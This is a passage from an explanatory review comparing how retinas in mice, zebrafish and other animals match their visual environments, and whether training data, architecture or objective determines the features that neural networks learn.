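The network that could only move developed a fovea. It used the coarse outer points to find the digit, then moved the fine central ones onto it. The network that could zoom did not need a permanent sharp region, because it could shrink its whole grid around the digit.

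Both networks learned from the same images with the same objective, so the actions available to them explain why only one developed a fovea. In animals, the counterpart is the body an animal inherits, including how far its eyes can turn. The images also had an effect, but it depended on the available actions. Varying the size of the digits strengthened the contrast between centre and edge only in the network that could not zoom.

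The lower error of the learned layouts is weaker evidence that a fovea is useful, because those layouts spread to the edges of the image while the fixed grid covered only the middle. Wider coverage alone would probably have reduced the error.

The images were also far simpler than natural scenes, and the digits were equally likely to appear anywhere. Cheung and colleagues therefore did not test the terrain hypothesis, but their method could be used to test it. If the digits appeared only along a horizontal band, a network that could barely move its sampling points should learn a streak, while one that could move them freely might still learn a fovea. The second result would fit the meadowlark, which can turn its head and eyes to scan a grassland.

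The layout of the eye also affects how an animal uses it. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave an artificial agent a simulated fovea and trained it to understand scenes. It came to look where people look, such as at faces, text and objects that someone in the picture is holding. Agents trained to search or to classify scenes matched human gaze less well, and so did agents whose peripheral vision was better or worse than a person's.

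### Which explanation predicts what

Eye size is the best single predictor of how much detail an animal can resolve, but it doesn't predict where on the retina vision is sharpest. Scene statistics are most useful for predicting the shape of that sharpest region. Even for shape, the evidence from mammals shows a clearer link with feeding on the ground than with living in open country, and the exceptions among birds are hard to dismiss.

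Mammals that hunt tend to have somewhat higher acuity than other mammals with eyes of the same size, and the need to find food from a distance may have a similar effect in birds. The effect of having to escape predators is harder to judge, because a grazing animal on a plain should have a visual streak whether natural selection fitted its retina to the scene or to the predators in it. Knowing how freely an animal can move its eyes and head would improve any of these predictions, but the simple terrain hypothesis leaves this out.

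## Does the code change within one eye, from ground to sky?

Different parts of one retina face different parts of the world, so researchers can compare codes without comparing species. The cells that face the sky and the cells that face the ground share the same genes, body and lifetime, so a difference in their codes cannot come from ancestry or eye size, as a difference between a mouse and a monkey could. Genes can still make the two halves of an eye develop differently, but researchers would then need to explain why natural selection favoured that difference.

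Comparing the codes for ground and sky within one eye works only if each part of the retina keeps facing the same part of the scene. People constantly point their foveas at new objects, but a mouse's eye movements mostly compensate for its head movements, which keeps the horizon at roughly the same place on the retina. The lens turns the image upside down, so the sky falls on the lower half of the retina and the ground on the upper half.

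### Three predictions for the mouse

Gupta and colleagues calculated how a mouse's receptive fields should change with elevation, using 50,000 small patches from the images that Abballe and Asari took at mouse height. They added random noise to each patch to represent errors in the photoreceptors. A simulated ganglion cell multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results to give its response, r. The best weights, w, minimised

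average of |r| + λ × Σ wᵢ²dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the squared distance of pixel i from the middle of the receptive field, and λ sets the penalty on distant connections. The sum of the squared weights stayed fixed, because otherwise the cell could have minimised its activity by ignoring the image.

Light from the sky is brighter and varies more than light from the ground. The model assumes the same noise everywhere, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises from ground to sky. This has three consequences.

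First, surrounds should be stronger in cells that face the sky. The surround predicts the centre's signal from neighbouring signals, and noise in those signals makes the prediction less accurate. Suppose that the centre and two neighbouring points share a signal with a variance of 1, and that each neighbour has independent noise with a variance of n. The best prediction gives each neighbour a weight of 1/(2 + n). With little noise (n = 0.1), the two weights add up to 0.95, so the cell should subtract nearly the full average of its neighbours' signals. With a lot of noise (n = 2), they add up to only 0.5.

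Centres should also be smaller in cells that face the sky, where there is less noise. Averaging four receptors reduces a noise variance of 2 to 0.5, which is worth some loss of detail, but it gains little when the variance is already 0.1.

At the horizon, the upper half of the surround should be stronger than the lower half. For example, if the neighbour below has half the signal amplitude of the neighbour above, and both have a noise variance of 0.25, the best weights are 0.67 for the upper neighbour and 0.33 for the lower one.

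The model does not need to assume constant noise, because photon noise would also leave the signal-to-noise ratio higher in the sky. Gupta and colleagues created an artificial horizon by joining random pictures of the upper view to random pictures of the lower view, which probably makes the change more abrupt than in many real scenes. The model predicts only the direction of each trend, not its size.

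### Mapping 31,135 receptive fields

To test the predictions, Gupta and colleagues used mice whose ganglion cells contained a fluorescent calcium sensor. They removed the retinas, showed them flickering checkerboards, and filmed the cells' activity through a microscope. By filming several areas in turn, they covered up to 40 percent of a retina. They mapped 31,135 receptive fields in 11 retinas and measured the centre and surround of each.

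They then recorded from three awake mice, in the part of the superior colliculus where the ganglion cells' fibres end. This gave about 10,000 usable receptive fields from eyes with working pupils and normal support tissue. Eye movements blurred the measured receptive fields horizontally, so they analysed only the vertical profiles.

| Property | Prediction | Isolated retinas | Awake mice |
|---|---|---|---|
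| Strength of surround relative to centre | Rises from ground to sky | Rose in every retina | Rose |
| Size of centre | Falls from ground to sky | Fell | Fell |
| Imbalance between upper and lower surround | Greatest at the horizon | Greatest in a streak at the horizon | Present over much of the visual field |

Horizontal position had much less effect, as the model predicts. The isolated retinas were tested only against an evenly lit background, so the pattern cannot be a brief adjustment to a bright sky and a dark floor.

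Gupta and colleagues also sorted the cells into ten groups by the time course of their responses, and all three trends were significant in every group. Some groups contained several cell types, so part of a trend could come from a change in the mix of types across the retina. But in other groups the cells were spaced in a regular mosaic, which suggests that they were of a single type.

The results for the horizon are less convincing than those for surround strength and centre size. The isolated retinas had a narrow streak of lopsided surrounds, while the awake mice had them over a wide area. Gupta and colleagues consider both patterns consistent with the theory, because the light also changes gradually above the horizon. They suggest that the streak should be narrower in bright light and the whole pattern more uniform in dim light. Recording from the same cells at both light levels would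 test this.

### The ultraviolet gradient

The receptive fields may change partly because the opsins in the cones change. Cones that face the sky contain mostly ultraviolet opsin, and those that face the ground contain mostly green opsin.

The opsin gradient complicates the results from isolated retinas. The microscope's light saturated the rods and the green-sensitive pathway, so the maps mainly show responses to ultraviolet light. Cells that face the ground receive little ultraviolet signal, however they are wired. Where one opsin replaces the other, the sky side of a cell's surround receives more ultraviolet signal than the ground side, which would make the surround lopsided. Gupta and colleagues accept that the gradient is part of the mechanism, but it cannot be the only part, because the trends remained in awake mice, whose rods and green-sensitive cones were not saturated.

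Abballe and Asari tested whether natural scenes explain the opsin gradient, using the image collection that Gupta and colleagues later used. They concluded that the gradient is not the best arrangement for transmitting information. Ultraviolet contrast was higher than green contrast above the horizon and lower below it. The cones dominated by ultraviolet opsin are also more sensitive to contrast. Laughlin's argument about the fly implies that a highly sensitive cell suits a narrow range of contrasts, so these cones should face the ground rather than the sky.

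Abballe and Asari reached the same conclusion by measuring how similar neighbouring points were. In the sky, neighbouring points were more alike in ultraviolet than in green, so the eye should need fewer ultraviolet cones than green ones to sample it. But the part of the mouse retina that views the sky has more ultraviolet cones.

Both arguments depend on limited capacity being the main problem. If noise in the photoreceptors matters more, the eye should favour the stronger signal, which in the sky is ultraviolet. The same photographs could therefore justify either the mouse's arrangement or its reverse, depending on how noisy the photoreceptors are, which neither study measured.

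The main behavioural explanation is predator detection. Baden, Schubert and colleagues (2013) reported in *A Tale of Two Retinal Domains* that sky-facing cones respond especially well to dark contrasts. Mice freeze or flee from dark shapes overhead within 200 milliseconds, according to Medical Xpress (2013). The researchers think such a fast reaction needs a pathway specialised for dark contrasts, starting at the cones.

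Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Mouse retinal specializations reflect knowledge of natural environment statistics*, filmed a black drone approaching at dusk, to imitate a bird of prey. The drone was much easier to see in ultraviolet than in green. They also filmed fields where mice live and found more dark than bright contrast above the horizon, especially in ultraviolet and at scales of several degrees. In published recordings from the sky-facing part of the retina, OFF cells with large receptive fields outnumbered their ON counterparts. But Qiu and colleagues had no matching recordings from the ground-facing part, so they could not show that the balance of OFF and ON cells changes across the eye.

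Comparisons with other species give mixed support to both explanations. Steppe mice, which live in the open, have the gradient, while wood mice, which live in forests and shrubs, lack it. The input-statistics and predator explanations both predict this difference, because a forest has a less distinct horizon and a less visible sky. However, Abballe and Asari note that some species in the house mouse's genus also lack the gradient. Gupta and colleagues list European moles and the cururo, a burrowing Chilean rodent, among the mammals that have a similar gradient. Animals that live mostly underground have little need to detect things in the sky, so they may have inherited the gradient from ancestors that lived on the surface, or it may be a by-product of how the eye develops.

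### Colour zones in mice and zebrafish

Mice and zebrafish are a better test for colour because the colourful part of the scene seems to be in opposite places for the two species.

Qiu and colleagues found that the ultraviolet and green signals differed more above the horizon than below it, except in the brightest scenes. In mice, colour-opponent ganglion cells are more common in the part of the retina that faces the sky. *Asymmetric distribution of color-opponent response types across mouse visual cortex* reports a similar imbalance in the cortex.

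To find out whether the scenes alone could produce this difference, Qiu and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They trained one set on scenes from above the horizon and another on scenes from below, using the same architecture and objective, with ten random starting points for each set. Colour-opponent filters were significantly more common in the networks trained on the upper scenes (p = 0.012).

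The data therefore caused the difference in colour coding, but the training method also affected the filters. Qiu and colleagues chose training penalties that produced smooth filters with a centre and a surround. When they used a standard whitening calculation instead, all 162 filters were colour-opponent for the upper scenes, compared with 143 for the lower scenes. The upper scenes still produced more colour-opponent filters, but the size of the difference depended on the method.

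In the shallow waters where zebrafish live, most of the colour is at or below the horizon. Zimmermann, Nevala and colleagues (2018), in *Zebrafish Differentially Process Color across Visual Space to Match Natural Scenes*, measured 1,000 spectra in each of 31 underwater scenes in West Bengal, India. They then recorded from 6,565 output terminals of bipolar cells in 12 larvae and got usable responses from 4,099 terminals. The circuits for upward vision were largely insensitive to colour, while colour-opponent circuits mostly covered the horizon and the view below, as the researchers had expected from the scenes.

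Mice have more colour-opponent cells facing up, while zebrafish have more facing down or sideways. The statistics of the two habitats predict this reversal, which a developmental rule shared by all vertebrates would not.

The comparison is weakest for the mouse. Abballe and Asari found plenty of colour contrast below the horizon too, and argued that colour contrast could not explain why the mouse's colour circuits face the sky. They may disagree with Qiu and colleagues because the two studies measured contrast at different scales. Abballe and Asari used patches about 0.4 degrees across, while Qiu and colleagues used patches of 2 to 14 degrees and found the largest differences in the larger ones. Mouse ganglion cells have receptive fields several degrees wide, so the larger patches are probably more relevant.

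### The zebrafish's strike zone

Scene statistics explain less about the part of the zebrafish retina that looks forwards and slightly upwards. Larvae use this "strike zone" to hunt single-celled organisms such as paramecia. Yoshimatsu, Schröder and colleagues (2020), in *Fovea-like Photoreceptor Specializations Underlie Single UV Cone Driven Prey-Capture Behavior in Zebrafish*, filmed paramecia in a sunlit tank. The paramecia were hard to see against the background in yellow light, but appeared as bright moving dots in ultraviolet light, where the background nearly disappeared.

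Larvae tried to catch paramecia more often under ultraviolet light than under yellow light of the same intensity. Destroying their ultraviolet cones eliminated the difference, so it depends on these cones.

The prey is so small that the eye can barely detect it. At 3.25 millimetres, a paramecium 0.1 millimetres long spans 1.8 degrees, and it probably stimulates only one ultraviolet cone at a time. The cones in the strike zone are well suited to this task:

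- They are about three times as densely packed as elsewhere.
- The part of each cone that captures light is 9 micrometres long, compared with 0.6 in the neighbouring cones that look further up. This makes a cone about 14 times as likely to absorb a photon.
- They respond strongly to flashes as short as 20 milliseconds and recover slowly, which may help later cells combine signals as the prey moves from cone to cone.

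Together, the differences in density and photon capture make the zone about 42 times as sensitive to ultraviolet light as the least sensitive region. Elsewhere in the eye, some ultraviolet cones respond more strongly to darkening, which could help a larva notice a predator's silhouette.

A code that gives extra weight to errors about prey would explain this concentration of resources better than one designed to reconstruct the whole scene. The statistics still help explain why the zone relies on ultraviolet cones, because the background is simplest in ultraviolet light and the prey stands out.

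### Looking forwards instead of up

Comparing cells from side to side, at a constant elevation, avoids the difference between sky and ground. *Task-specific regional circuit adaptations in distinct mouse retinal ganglion cells* (Oesterle, Ran et al., 2025) does this for one type, the sustained ON alpha cell. In the temporal part of the retina (the side nearest the ear), these cells receive light from in front of the mouse, and mice keep the image of a cricket there while they hunt it. In the nasal part, these cells receive light from the side and behind.

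Oesterle and colleagues filled single ganglion cells with a calcium dye and recorded responses to a small spot and a much larger one at 882 sites along the cells' branches. In forward-looking cells, the larger spot suppressed the response at 39 percent of sites, a sign of a strong surround. Such sites were rare in nasal cells. Separate recordings showed the same difference in the signals arriving from bipolar cells, so the difference begins before the ganglion cell.

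Oesterle and colleagues simulated populations of these cells to find out whether strong surrounds help with hunting. They showed the simulated cells reconstructions of what mice saw while chasing crickets, and trained a small network to detect the cricket from the cells' responses.

| Simulated cells | Input from bipolar cells | Cricket detection |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking | Strong surrounds only | Best |
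| Forward-looking | Strong and weak surrounds, as in the real cells | Good, especially within 20 cm |
| Forward-looking | Weak surrounds only | Significantly worse |
| Nasal | Weak surrounds only | About the same as forward-looking cells with weak surrounds |

The nasal cells had larger branches and wider spacing, but this made little difference, so the surrounds accounted for most of the improvement.

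Oesterle and colleagues interpret the cells as specialised for catching prey. The simulation shows that strong surrounds would help, but not that natural selection favoured them for this reason. Strong surrounds also remove predictable background, as efficient coding requires. The researchers did not calculate which surrounds would carry the most information, or test a task on which the nasal cells' weak surrounds would be better. The views came from a well-lit artificial arena, where a cricket may stand out more than it does in grass.

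These results mostly add to those of Gupta and colleagues, whose calcium sensor was missing from nearly all alpha cells. The ten groups they studied hardly changed from side to side, so the alpha cell is probably an exception.

The two studies may conflict on one point, though. Gupta and colleagues found the weakest surrounds in cells that face the ground. Oesterle and colleagues found strong surrounds at 36 percent of the sites in ground-facing alpha cells, while their only sky-facing cell resembled the nasal ones. They recorded too few of these cells to establish a reversed trend, but their result makes it doubtful that ground-facing cells have the weakest surrounds in every cell type.

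Light level could also affect the comparison. Other researchers recorded in near darkness and found weak surrounds in sustained ON alpha cells across the retina. Oesterle and colleagues used daylight levels and suggest that this difference in light is the main reason for the disagreement.

Other cell types also change their function across the eye. Oesterle and colleagues describe the JAM-B cell, which is modestly selective for the direction of motion where it faces the ground and colour-opponent where it faces the sky. Varying only the size and surround strength of a single receptive field would not capture this change.

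### Brightness and danger

For a mouse, the sky is both brighter than the ground and more dangerous. *What and Where*, a review of how vision varies with location, gives overhead predators as an example of something that changes both the statistics of the visual input and its importance. Comparing sky and ground therefore cannot fully separate explanations based on input statistics from those based on behaviour.

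The three trends in receptive fields are somewhat better evidence for input statistics, because Gupta and colleagues calculated them without information about predators and they appeared in many kinds of cell. A need to detect hawks could also favour small centres and strong surrounds in the sky-facing cells, but it would not obviously explain lopsided surrounds at the horizon. The opsin gradient is more ambiguous, because the statistical argument can support a gradient in either direction.

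Studying rodents that live on pale desert sand could help distinguish the two explanations. Sand reflects much more light than grass or soil, so the difference in brightness between ground and sky is smaller, while birds of prey still attack from above. Receptive fields should change less with elevation in these rodents than in a grassland relative if the brightness difference determines them, and about as much if predators do.

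### Inherited or learned?

The mice that Gupta and colleagues studied were 5 to 12 weeks old and lived in laboratory housing, so they had not learned the pattern from open fields. The zebrafish larvae in the strike-zone experiments were only seven or eight days old. The match with wild scenes is therefore probably largely inherited in both species.

But laboratory animals do have visual experience. A cage with a lamp above it is bright at the top and dark at the bottom, which might be enough to adjust surrounds in the right direction as the retina matures. Whitney and colleagues found that mice raised in darkness still formed every type of ganglion cell, but they did not map how receptive fields change from ground to sky.

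A more direct experiment would be to raise some mice in darkness and others in cages lit from below, then map their retinas as Gupta and colleagues did. If the pattern is fully inherited, it should be the same in both groups as in ordinary mice. If it depends on experience, it should be weak in the dark-raised mice and reversed, or at least weaker, in those lit from below. The experiment would also need to measure the opsin gradient separately in each group, because an inherited gradient could preserve part of the pattern even if the wiring had changed.

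## Networks with data and architecture varied separately

Even within one retina, the input and its importance to the animal change together from ground to sky. Neural networks allow cleaner comparisons because a researcher can train one architecture on different images, or different architectures on the same images, and then record every unit's response to any picture. It is hard, however, to decide whether two trained networks have the same features.

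### Two ways to compare networks

A unit in one network has no obvious counterpart in another. Two networks that start from different random weights may represent the same property with different units or spread it across several, and they may have different numbers of units. Researchers therefore compare how the networks respond to the same set of images.

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without matching their units. For each network, the researcher measures the distance between its responses to every pair of images. The researcher then correlates the two lists of distances. If both networks respond to a cat much as they do to a dog, and quite differently to a truck, the correlation is high regardless of which units produce the responses.

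Mahner and colleagues instead matched individual dimensions when they compared 162 vision models. Each model has 50 dimensions, and an image's loading on a dimension measures how strongly the image expresses it. They paired the dimensions of two models one to one and scored each pair by the squared cosine of the angle between their loadings. The score is 1 if the loadings are proportional and 0 if no image loads on both dimensions. They then corrected the scores for chance agreement. A dimension's universality is its average score across all the other models.

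One-to-one matching can give a low score to two models that represent the same information but divide it up differently. Suppose one model has a single dimension for animals, with equal loadings on ten birds and ten mammals, and another has separate dimensions for birds and mammals. The animal dimension can pair with only one of them, and the squared cosine for that pair is 0.5, even though both models represent all twenty animals.

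The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose two networks each arrange six pictures in three close pairs: a cat and a dog, a car and a truck, and an apple and a pear. The pictures in each pair are 1 unit apart in both networks. In network A, the animals are 3 units from the fruit, and the vehicles are 10 units from both. In network B, the vehicles are 3 units from the fruit, and the animals are 10 units from both. Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a measure based on nearest neighbours gives a perfect score. But the correlation between the two networks' pairwise distances is only 0.17.

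### Scores that grow with the network

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that vision and language models become more alike as they grow, and proposes that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that much of the apparent convergence depends on the measure, because some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

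One widely used score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, then scales the total so that a network compared with itself scores 1. Unrelated units usually covary slightly by chance, and wide networks have many pairs of units, so these small covariances add up and inflate the score. If two networks with *d* units each respond at random to *n* images, the score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 images, that gives 0.16 for networks of 200 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. Real networks spread their activity less evenly over their units, so the inflation is usually smaller.

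Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the images for one network, so that its response to a cat might be paired with the other's response to a truck. They repeated this many times, found the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the raw scores so that this threshold became zero. If the threshold is 0.50, for example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. When the reported score was the best match among many layers, they repeated the search across layers for each shuffle.

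Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, tested on 1,024 images with matching text, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. CKA scores also no longer rose systematically with model size. For a measure of whether the models agreed on each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation with ability stayed at about 0.85. Chance has little effect on this measure, since two unrelated networks would share only about 1 percent of neighbours at any width.

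The models therefore seem to converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the overall arrangement. This is a weaker form of universality than Huh and colleagues proposed. It also complicates any comparison of architecture with data, because two architectures usually differ in width and depth, and an uncorrected score could reflect that difference in size rather than a difference in features.

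### The same architecture with different images

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared networks' weights rather than their responses. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Each layer receives several maps of the image, called channels. Its filters combine neighbouring points within each map and combine the maps with one another, and the researchers analysed these two operations separately.

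For the spatial part, they looked for the patterns that accounted for most of the variation among the filters, much as the zebrafish researchers did with underwater spectra. From the second layer onwards, the same few patterns appeared with filters 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide. The patterns were also similar across three collections of photographs, and appeared even when every image had a random label.

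The researchers then fixed the spatial patterns and trained only the weights that combine channels. The order of channels is arbitrary, so before comparing two networks they rotated one's responses to line up with the other's. They trained some of the networks on different kinds of object, including two sets of 100 categories with no overlap. The main patterns in these networks' weights agreed closely in the early layers and gradually less in deeper ones. We would expect this if early layers represent regularities that all photographs share and later layers separate the particular categories in the training set.

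The agreement in early layers fits the view that data determine features but doesn't establish that view. Every network in the comparison had the same architecture, and all the images were natural photographs, so either could explain the agreement. Training the same architecture on images without natural statistics would help separate the two explanations.

Images and architecture together were not enough to determine the code, and the random labels provide evidence that the objective also mattered. Networks that learned random labels had channel weights quite unlike those of networks that learned the true labels for the same images. Their similarity was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the most that two samples of the same code could reach. But two networks that learned different sets of random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer.

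Mahner and colleagues more recently found the same pattern across layers in many architectures. Average universality fell from 0.377 near the input to 0.349 in the middle, 0.243 in late layers and 0.196 in the layer just before the output. They compared each layer only with layers at a similar depth in other models, so the figures are not strictly comparable across depths. Even so, the decline suggests that the features nearest the input, which are the most relevant to retinas, are the most widely shared.

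### Blurred and low-contrast images

Babies have poor acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision, while vision networks are normally trained on sharp images from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to filter a network's training images. The images were blurred, faint in colour and missing their weaker contrasts early in training, then gradually became clearer. All the networks were tested on sharp images.

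The researchers measured shape bias with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of choices that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96. A standard network trained on 1.5 million photographs scored 0.34. The same architecture scored 0.90 with the version of the filtering that most favoured shape. With another version, it scored 0.70 and recognised ordinary objects slightly better (65.0 percent correct, against 63.0).

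Lu and colleagues then simulated the development of acuity, contrast and colour in different combinations.

| Aspects of development simulated | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Acuity, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Contrast mattered much more than blur. Strong contrasts tend to mark the outlines of objects and weak ones tend to belong to textures, so removing the weak ones leaves the network mostly shape to learn from.

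The filtering raised shape bias in eight other architectures. These included transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image directly instead of only through small local filters. With ordinary training, most networks have a shape bias between 0.2 and 0.4, whatever their architecture. Changing the input evidently affected shape bias more than changing the architecture did.

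The effect depended on the order of the training data as well as its overall statistics. When the researchers applied the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour in random order, the network made fewer choices based on shape.

Shape bias measures a network's choices, and networks can make the same choice using different features. A test by Lu and colleagues, using scenes whose parts together form a hidden abstract shape, gives some evidence that the features themselves changed. The filtered network with the strongest shape bias identified 36 percent of the shapes, compared with 9 percent for the standard network. Its internal responses also grouped the pictures by shape, while the standard network's grouped them by scene. Most of these comparisons use one training run per condition, but the effect is large and appeared with three collections of images.

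### Hearing in altered worlds

Researchers studying hearing have changed the training environment more drastically. *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted to real-world environments* (Francl and McDermott, 2022) describes a network that was given simulated human ears and trained to locate sounds in virtual rooms. The network developed many characteristics of human hearing, including a bias towards the start of a sound, which helps people ignore echoes. Networks trained in virtual worlds without echoes, background noise or natural sounds behaved less like people.

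In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) varied both the simulated ear and the training sounds. Their networks judged pitch as people do only when trained on natural sounds with a simulated ear that preserved the precise timing of sound waves. This resembles the findings on colour vision, where the signals available to later cells depend on both the light and the animal's opsins.

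Later studies extended this approach. The title of *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding in hearing* (2024) indicates that the importance of precise timing depends on the task, so the objective plays a part too. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) trained networks to recognise everyday sounds and found that those with larger training sets better matched both human behaviour and brain responses. This is evidence that the amount of data matters, but not necessarily that its statistics do.

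Architecture seems to matter less in these experiments. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* (2025) used at least three architectures for each task and found similar results with all. But all were convolutional networks that earlier searches had selected for good performance, so they cover a narrow range of designs. These studies also mostly compared behaviour, so they show less about features than the comparisons of weights do.

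### Different architectures with similar data

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared 224 vision models by how well they predicted activity in the human visual cortex. With other factors held constant, changing the architecture from convolutional to transformer made little difference, as did changing the training objective. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect. However, many models predicted the brain equally well even though their representations clearly differed, so this test may be too lenient to detect the effects of architecture.

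Mahner and colleagues used most of the same models but asked which dimensions recur across models. They ran several comparisons in which one factor changed and the others stayed roughly constant.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Effect on average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (64 models, including 34 convolutional networks and 21 transformers) | Training images and objective | Not significant (p = 0.33) |
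| Task (23 models) | Architecture and training images | Large (p < 0.001) |
| Standard or much larger version of ImageNet (12 models) | Type of architecture | None detected |
| Collection of web images (7 models) | Architecture and objective | Less variation than among random sets of 7 models |
| Subject of training images (4 models) | Architecture and objective | 0.056 for faces, 0.086 for scenes, 0.102 and 0.106 for varied objects |

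Architecture explains an estimated 7 percent of the variation between models, but the confidence interval extends to 29 percent, so the result is less conclusive than it may seem from the p-value.

An average score could also hide a difference between architectures, because convolutional networks and transformers could have the same average universality even if each group shared a different set of dimensions. To check for this, the researchers scored each dimension using only models from other classes of architecture. These scores correlated at 0.83 with the originals, so dimensions that recur widely tend to recur across architectures.

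The training task had the clearest effect. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the network that removed noise from images had the least universal ones. All of these networks scored well below the typical model, but the differences between them show that the objective affects how widely features are shared, even when the images and architecture are the same.

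The effect of training data depends on how different the data sets are. Seven large collections of web images produced much the same scores, while a collection of faces produced a score about half that of a collection of varied objects. The face collection is more than twice the size of the standard ImageNet set, so a shortage of images cannot explain its lower score. This fits the prediction that features should differ once the data differ enough. But the evidence comes from only four networks, and the test images were everyday objects, which probably put the network trained on faces at a disadvantage.

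Simon and colleagues describe work in which convolutional networks and transformers learned to turn random noise into pictures. Given the same noise, the two architectures produced nearly identical pictures, so they had learned almost the same overall transformation from their data, although their internal features could still differ.

Language models allow a similar test. *Towards Universality* (2025) compared a transformer with Mamba after both had trained on the same large collection of text. Mamba reads text in order and keeps a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier word. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that are each active only occasionally, and found that most features in one model had a similar counterpart in the other. The circuits that continue a repeated sequence also had similar structures. Unlike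 the transformer, though, Mamba stored information about a word one position later in the text.

These results are good evidence that very different architectures can develop similar features. They don't show that the text was the cause, because both models also had the same objective, predicting the next word. Separating the effects of text and objective would require training both architectures on the same text with a different objective, or on very different text with the same objective.

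### Similarity before any training

If shared features came only from training data, untrained networks should have none in common. Mahner and colleagues tested this by analysing how 79 architectures with random weights responded to the same object images used for the trained models.

| Dimensions scored | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Trained networks | 0.196 |
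| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Pixels of the images | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

When compared with trained networks, the untrained networks scored only slightly higher than random noise (0.047 against 0.030). Training therefore accounts for nearly all of the dimensions that trained networks share. But the untrained networks also shared dimensions with one another, with an average score of 0.223. Scores are corrected for chance, so networks with nothing in common would score close to zero. The trained networks scored lower, at 0.196, but this is not evidence that untrained networks are more alike than trained ones, because the two scores come from comparisons with different sets of models.

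Untrained networks were not trained on any data or objective, so the similarity between them must come from their architecture, the test images, or both. Simon and colleagues mention a mathematical reason to expect some agreement. When a layer has many random units, the differences between individual units average out, much as the share of heads settles near one half over many coin tosses. The pattern of similarities among images then depends on the architecture and the images, and hardly at all on the particular random weights.

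This explains why two copies of one architecture should agree, but the 79 architectures were all different. They may agree because most of them share some design choices, such as combining nearby points in the image. Or similarities already present in the images may survive almost any processing. Mahner and colleagues compared the pixels only with trained networks, so their results do not distinguish these possibilities.

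The dimensions that untrained networks share are also somewhat related to human judgments. In one experiment, people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Untrained networks predicted the choice 35.2 percent of the time, barely above the 33.3 percent expected by chance, while trained networks predicted it 43.8 percent of the time. Among the untrained networks, those with more universal dimensions predicted the choices better (a correlation of 0.67). But their universality was almost unrelated to how well they predicted activity in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (a correlation of 0.06, against 0.74 for trained networks).

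Architecture therefore creates some shared structure before any learning, but it contributes little to the features that trained networks share. Researchers who find that two trained networks are similar should compare them with untrained copies before attributing the similarity to the training data.

### A bottleneck that changes the filters

The clearest evidence against the view that data alone determines a network's features comes from a network built to resemble the early visual system. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks to name the objects in small greyscale photographs. The first layers stood for the retina and the later ones for the visual cortex. The researchers varied the number of channels leaving the retina, which is analogous to the number of fibres in the optic nerve.

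When the network's retina had many output channels, its units developed filters for edges at particular angles, like many cells in the visual cortex. With few output channels, the same training produced round receptive fields with a centre and an opposing surround, like those of many ganglion cells. Filters for edges at particular angles then appeared just after this bottleneck, where the network again had many channels, so a single network reproduced the change in receptive fields from retina to cortex.

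A likely reason is that edge filters take up many channels. A filter for horizontal edges hardly responds to vertical ones, so covering every angle requires several filters at each point in the image. A round filter responds to edges at any angle, so it is a better choice when there is room for only a few channels. Later layers can then detect a vertical edge by combining the outputs of several round filters in a vertical line.

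The wide and narrow networks trained on the same photographs with the same objective, but changing the number of channels changed the kind of feature that appeared. The images alone were therefore not enough to predict the result, as was also the case for the network that developed a fovea only when it could not zoom.

Supporters of efficient coding could fairly reply that their theory has always included limited capacity. But the bottleneck is part of the architecture, so this reply does not support the stronger claim that shared data, rather than shared architecture, makes features alike. The photographs still matter, since a round filter with an opposing surround is useful only if neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. Data and architecture interact here, so it may not make sense to ask which of them determines the filter.

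Lindsey and colleagues also varied the number of layers after the retina. With few later layers, the retina's units became nonlinear detectors that discarded much of the image and kept what helped to name objects. The retina passed on a more faithful, nearly linear copy of the image when more layers followed it. They therefore predicted that animals with simple visual brains would have specialised retinas, while primate retinas would encode most of the scene.

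This prediction fits several animals already discussed. The frog has highly selective ganglion cells even though its optic nerve is a fairly mild bottleneck, so the simplicity of its brain may be the more important limit. The prediction also supports the suggestion that primates can rely on more linear cells than striped mice do because primates have a larger visual cortex. If so, two animals could look at the same scenes for the same purpose and still need different retinas because the rest of their visual pathways differ.

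## Does the argument from animals to networks hold?

Species that live in different habitats often have different retinas. These differences can support only one of the three claims behind the inference that training data, rather than architecture, determine a neural network's features.

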